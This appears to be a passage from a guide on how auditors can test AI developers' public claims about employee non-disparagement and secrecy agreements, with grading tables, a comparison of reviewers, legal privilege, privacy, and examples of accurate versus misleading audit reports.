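Anthropic's commitment still leaves room for a ban on criticism that isn't about safety, and it does not define "safety concerns". A warning that a model helps people make weapons clearly counts, but an objection to selling the model to an army, like the one that led Sofia Liguori to leave Google DeepMind, might not. The commitment also does not release anyone from an agreement signed before Anthropic adopted it. "Will not impose" most naturally refers to new agreements, though a former employee could argue that keeping an old clause in force also imposes it.

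The policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic has followed its "main procedural commitments". It does not list these commitments. An auditor would therefore need to ask whether the reviewer reads any employment agreements, because the commitment about them is untested until someone does.

Anyone grading a public assurance should save a dated copy. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public list of versions, which shows that four took effect between February and May 2026, before version 3.4. Graders have to compare an agreement signed in March with the wording in force at the time.

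### Questionnaires, prospectuses and denials

Companies also describe their agreements in response to outside questionnaires, such as the one the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sends for its AI Safety Index. These answers are also claims to be graded, and they count as evidence only if whoever asked the questions also read the contracts. A high score based on the company's own answers adds no further evidence.

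A share prospectus deserves more weight, because American investors can sue over a materially false statement in one. An auditor should search the prospectus of any AI developer that sells shares to the public for statements about employee agreements. The absence of any mention of these agreements proves little, because lawyers include what they think matters to investors.

A company that has settled with the SEC, for example over an award waiver, may now publicly deny the agency's findings. For more than fifty years, the SEC would not settle a case with a penalty unless the company promised not to do so. The SEC (2026) ended that policy on 18 May 2026.

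The auditor should separate the factual and legal claims in a company's denial. Suppose the company says, "Our agreements never took away anyone's award, and we never broke the rule." The auditor can check the first claim against the signed agreements. If they contain the waiver, they contradict the claim, whatever the company agreed with the SEC. The second claim is a legal conclusion. A settled order gives the SEC's view, which no court has tested, so the auditor should report that the company and the SEC disagree, without deciding who is right.

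Companies that settled earlier can speak up too. The SEC left the old ban on criticism in their settlements but said it would not enforce it, much as Google has done with its former staff. The SEC also said it would not try to reopen a settlement if a company broke the ban, and it knew of no case in which it had ever tried to do so over a denial.

The change affects how an auditor interprets a company's silence. Before May 2026, a company that did not dispute an order might have been keeping its promise not to. Silence from a company that settles now is slightly better evidence that it accepts the findings, though its lawyers may have told it to keep quiet.

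### The claims and their grades

These grades are based on published documents and former staff's public statements. An auditor with access to the companies' files could confirm or refute most of the untested claims.

| Claim | Record that bears on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI never took back vested equity (May 2024) | Unit holdings of people who left without signing | Untested. No reported case contradicts it. |
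| OpenAI never threatened vested equity (a possible inference, which OpenAI did not claim) | Exit letter and emails to departing staff | Contradicted |
| "Vested equity is vested equity" (May 2024) | None | Too vague to test |
| The provision was in "previous exit docs" (May 2024) | Exit letter, General Release, Aestas agreement | Supported, but incomplete. "Previous" is doubtful. |
| Altman did not know (May 2024) | His signature of April 2023; drafts and emails | Untested. The signature counts against him. |
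| OpenAI was releasing former staff, except from mutual clauses (May 2024) | Messages that former staff received | Supported for some of them |
| OpenAI had voided the clauses for all staff, past and present (July 2024, as lawmakers described it) | Kwon's letter; the May and July messages | Contradicted for people with mutual clauses, untested for many others |
| OpenAI's handbook allows reports to any government agency (July 2024) | The handbook | Untested |
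| Anthropic never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity (July 2024) | Severance agreements and equity plan | Untested |
| Some of Anthropic's agreements were unclear about secrecy (July 2024) | The signed agreements | Untested as worded. One signatory contradicts the suggestion that none was explicit. |
| Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June (July 2024) | Agreements signed after that date | Untested |
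| Anthropic will not enforce old terms against people raising safety concerns (July 2024) | Its treatment of signatories who raise them | Untested |
| No Anthropic clause will prevent staff from raising safety concerns (July 2026) | Agreements signed under the policy | Untested |

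## Who does the checking and what their report can say

A company's own lawyers, its internal auditors, an outside firm or a regulator could check its files to test a claim that it has repaired its agreements. Those with the best access to the files are usually the least free to publish their findings.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it may publish |
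|---|---|---|---|
| The company's lawyers | Nearly everything, including legal advice | The company | What the company allows |
| Internal audit | Contracts, payroll and personnel files, and some legal files | The board of directors | Usually nothing without advice from lawyers or management |
| An outside firm | What its contract gives it | Whoever hired it | What its contract allows |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand, which rarely includes legal advice | The government and the courts | Usually its orders, seldom the evidence |

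The company's lawyers know where the settlements and warning letters are, and can judge whether a release letter actually frees anyone from the clause. But they may have drafted the clause, and their duty is to the company, so a former employee who tells them she is writing a critical article has in effect told the company.

Internal audit is a permanent team that checks how well a company manages its risks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. Schuett suggests it could also take reports from whistleblowers, but warns that senior management can capture it. That danger is serious here because senior executives' signatures were on OpenAI's exit papers, so an internal auditor would have been investigating some of the most powerful people in the company. Former staff may also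 never see the results. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of internal audit must seek advice from lawyers or senior management before releasing a final report outside the company, if the company requires it.

An outside firm's independence depends partly on who hires it. The US National Women's Soccer League and its players' union together commissioned a review of misconduct towards players, which two law firms published in 2022. Covington's *Report of the NWSL and NWSLPA Joint Investigative Team Released* (2022) describes more than 200 interviews, including with former players and coaches. Former staff of an AI developer rarely have a union, but a non-profit they trust could help choose the firm instead.

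Former staff may also talk more openly to an outsider. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of the whistleblowers they studied made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside. Some probably reported externally only because nobody inside had acted.

A regulator can compel a company to produce documents, but it checks compliance only with its own rules, and the SEC's rules do not cover staff talking to a newspaper.

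An AI developer could sensibly split the work between internal audit and an outside firm. Internal audit can compile the list of signatories and search new agreements throughout the year. The outside firm can then repeat some of those checks, contact former staff directly and publish the results.

The company must also decide what the firm should check. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own policy, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the policy is good enough. For example, the change for new hires at Google that International Business Times UK reported could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. An audit of remediation should therefore include both.

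None of the sources discussed here reports a published review of an AI developer that examined its employment agreements. Homewood and colleagues wrote in a May 2025 paper that Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission compliance reviews of their safety frameworks. The cheapest version they outline would rely on documents such as public policies and organisation charts, so the reviewer would not read signed exit agreements. The company would disclose only that a review had taken place.

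### Legal privilege

A company's records of how it dealt with its critics are likely to contain a lot of confidential legal advice, which the company can usually withhold under legal privilege. Before the joint review, the US Soccer Federation commissioned its own outside investigation of the women's league. Defector's *NWSL Report Reveals Systemic Abuse, Institutional Failures* quotes the investigators' complaint that one club, the Portland Thorns, claimed privilege to stop them from using a 2015 report. The federation had held a copy of that report for years.

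Companies can have an honest reason for refusing to show legal advice to an outside auditor. Under American law, sharing it can end attorney-client privilege, and someone suing the company could then demand the same papers.

In practice, the auditor can ask for facts rather than legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The company can therefore list every signatory that it or its law firms contacted about speaking out, with the date, method and outcome, and leave out the legal advice. The auditor can check the list against letters that former staff have kept and payments to law firms recorded in the company's accounts.

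If a law firm carries out the whole audit, the company may be able to claim privilege over the report itself. Before anyone knows the result, the company should commit in the contract to publishing the report.

### Permission to speak

Former staff may fear that talking to the auditor breaks the agreement she is checking, and under a secrecy clause like OpenAI's, it could. They may also fear retaliation. In Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowing cases, that fear discouraged reporting more than 40% of the time, and between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample favours famous cases, so the rates for ordinary former staff may be quite different.

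Kate Jenkins, Australia's Sex Discrimination Commissioner, faced this problem in a national inquiry into sexual harassment at work. Jenkins (2018) asked employers to announce that they would not enforce confidentiality terms against people who made submissions. According to The Canberra Times' *Public servants must clear extra hurdle to speak to sex harassment inquiry*, the request went to 120 chief executives, but only 18 employers had signed up when the article was published. Public servants had to contact an ethics advisory service, which would ask their agency for a waiver. Jenkins objected that this compromised their confidentiality.

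An auditor should therefore have the company send permission to every signatory before requesting any interviews, so that nobody has to reveal their identity by applying for it. The auditor should ask the company for this permission at the very start, because it can take time to issue. The bank ANZ issued its waiver in January 2019, about two months after Jenkins wrote, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *ANZ* (2019).

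The permission could read: "You may tell the auditor anything about your agreements with us and how we have applied them. You do not need to ask us first. We give up any right to treat this as a breach, and we will not try to find out who took part." Every company with rights under the agreements should sign it.

The report should also state its limits. The Australian Human Rights Commission warned that the Australian waivers covered only submissions to its inquiry. Likewise, someone allowed to speak to an auditor is still bound by her agreement when she speaks to a reporter, unless the company has also released her to do that.

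The company cannot give permission on behalf of other people. Racing Louisville, another club in the women's league, had signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement with Christy Holly, a coach it dismissed. WHYY's *5 takeaways from the report on abuse* quotes the federation's investigators as saying that the club cited its agreements with Holly in refusing to let even former employees answer questions about him. An AI developer could make the same argument about a founder who left under a mutual non-disparagement agreement. The auditor can ask the founder to consent as well. If the founder refuses, the auditor should report how many such agreements she could not examine.

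### Privacy

Privacy law in the UK and the EU generally allows a company to give an auditor former employees' addresses, though companies sometimes say that privacy law stops them. The company needs a lawful ground, such as a legitimate interest in having the check done. It must also tell people about the sharing, disclose no more than the auditor needs and protect data that it sends abroad.

For most of the work, the auditor needs a name, contact details, and the date and version of the agreement. She does not need the medical details in a discrimination settlement, so the company can black those out. For the signed agreements, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls that other industries use, such as supervised reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens.

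If the company still won't share addresses, the auditor can hire a mailing firm. The firm gets the addresses from the company and sealed letters from the auditor, and former staff reply directly to the auditor. But the auditor can't telephone people who don't answer.

### Listing tests or giving an opinion

An outside firm can write either an agreed-procedures report, which lists the tests it ran and what each one found, or an assurance report, which gives the firm's own conclusion about whether the company's claim is true. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes a standard for each, and American accountants have their own standards with much the same distinction.

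Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the firm and its client agree on the tests beforehand, and readers draw their own conclusions from the results. Another practitioner running the same test would have to be expected to reach the same finding. The report can therefore say that nine of the 260 documents contained the clause, but not that the company has "largely withdrawn" it. The IAASB accepts verbs such as "compare", "trace" and "inspect", and warns that "we certify" and "we verify" may imply an opinion.

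The main danger is that the company chooses easy tests. Suppose the firm agrees to trace 30 names from the company's mailing list to sent emails, finds an email for all 30, and reports this accurately. The test would still miss anyone left off the list. The firm must refuse work if it knows the tests are unsuitable for their purpose, for example because someone chose them to bias readers. But its report must also state that it does not vouch for the choice of tests. The standard lets the report's intended readers help agree on the tests, so a representative of former staff could insist on a search for missing names.

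The international ethics code for accountants requires objectivity for this work but not independence. A company that wants former staff to believe the report should require independence in the contract.

An assurance report requires more evidence. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the firm states its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company released everyone who signed." With limited assurance, the firm does less work and writes that nothing has come to its attention to make it believe the claim is materially wrong. It must add that this level gives substantially less assurance than the other. A press office could easily shorten the limited conclusion to "auditors found no problems".

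Assurance also requires criteria for judging the claim, and there are no accepted criteria for when a deterrent clause has been repaired. An agreed-procedures report is therefore probably the better place to start, though it leaves a former employee to work out for herself what a dozen test results mean.

For either kind of report, the firm can compare a release letter with an agreed text, but it needs an employment lawyer to judge whether the letter is legally effective. Under the agreed-procedures standard, the firm must assess that lawyer's competence and objectivity, which should rule out whoever drafted the letter. The IAASB (2026) amended both standards in January to reflect new ethics rules on using outside experts. WPK's *Narrow-Scope Amendments to IAASB Standards*, a notice from Germany's chamber of auditors, gives 15 December 2026 as the start date for work of this kind.

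### The same findings, written two ways

Suppose an AI developer announces that on 1 June 2026 it released everyone who had signed its non-disparagement clause, stopped using the clause and gave up enforcing it. Six months later an outside firm has mixed findings, and a careless author summarises them like this:

> We verified that the company has released its former employees and removed the clause from its agreements. It does not enforce the clause. Former employees confirmed that they feel free to speak.

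An accurate version is longer:

> By 30 November 2026, the company's records showed that it had delivered release letters to 343 of the 400 former employees we identified as signatories. It had left 50 people off its list, and letters to the other seven came back. Of 260 exit documents issued or signed since 1 June, nine contained the old clause. We wrote to 55 people whose letters the company had recorded as delivered. The 35 who replied all remembered the letter, and 28 knew they could now publish criticism. We found no action against the 14 public critics we identified. The company did not show us its law firms' bills, so we could have missed telephone calls from its lawyers to those critics.

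Every sentence in the short version is partly true. The company did release most signatories and remove the clause from most documents. But "its former employees" wrongly includes the 57 people who received nothing, and "does not enforce" presents the result of an incomplete search as a fact about the company. The last sentence is the worst, because seven of the 35 people who replied did not know that they could publish criticism.

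If the firm had agreed to give an assurance opinion, it could have reached a separate conclusion on each claim, which the IAASB allows:

| The company's claim | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It released everyone who signed | Adverse: the claim is wrong | 14% of signatories had received no letter |
| It stopped using the clause on 1 June | Qualified: true "except for" the cases described | The clause was in nine of 260 documents |
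| It has not enforced the clause | Disclaimer: the firm reaches no conclusion | The company withheld records that could show enforcement |

The second conclusion is debatable, because a strict auditor might decide that nine failures make the claim wrong. The firm and the company should therefore agree on the threshold before the search. The third could be a qualified conclusion if the missing bills covered only one small office. The firm should not average the three into an overall "satisfactory", because a clean template does not help someone who never got a letter.

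### When a second check is due

The company will probably respond to the report with more promises, such as writing to the 50 people it missed. Standard 15.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors requires internal auditors to ask about progress, carry out follow-up checks based on the risk, and record the status of each action. If management misses a deadline, the auditors must get and document an explanation. The head of internal audit then decides whether management has in effect accepted too much risk, and takes the matter to the board if senior management does not resolve it.

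The standard applies to auditors' recommendations and management's action plans, so a promise a chief executive makes on social media may never enter the tracking system. Someone should add it, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

An action can also be complete before anyone knows whether it worked. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, advises teams to decide how they will report actions that still need testing over time. A new template belongs in that group until staff have used it for some months. A letter to a signatory the company had missed can be checked much sooner, perhaps 60 days after the company promises to send it.

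Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for companies that want more than the minimum, and also discuss reviews triggered by particular events. For deterrent clauses, those events should include layoffs, the purchase of another company, a share sale and a former employee publishing a book.

How long the checks must continue depends on what the company promised. A valid written release is permanent once delivered, so nobody needs to check that person's letter again. If the company promised only not to enforce a clause, someone needs to check every year for as long as the clause remains in the contract, which could be fifty years for a lifetime ban.
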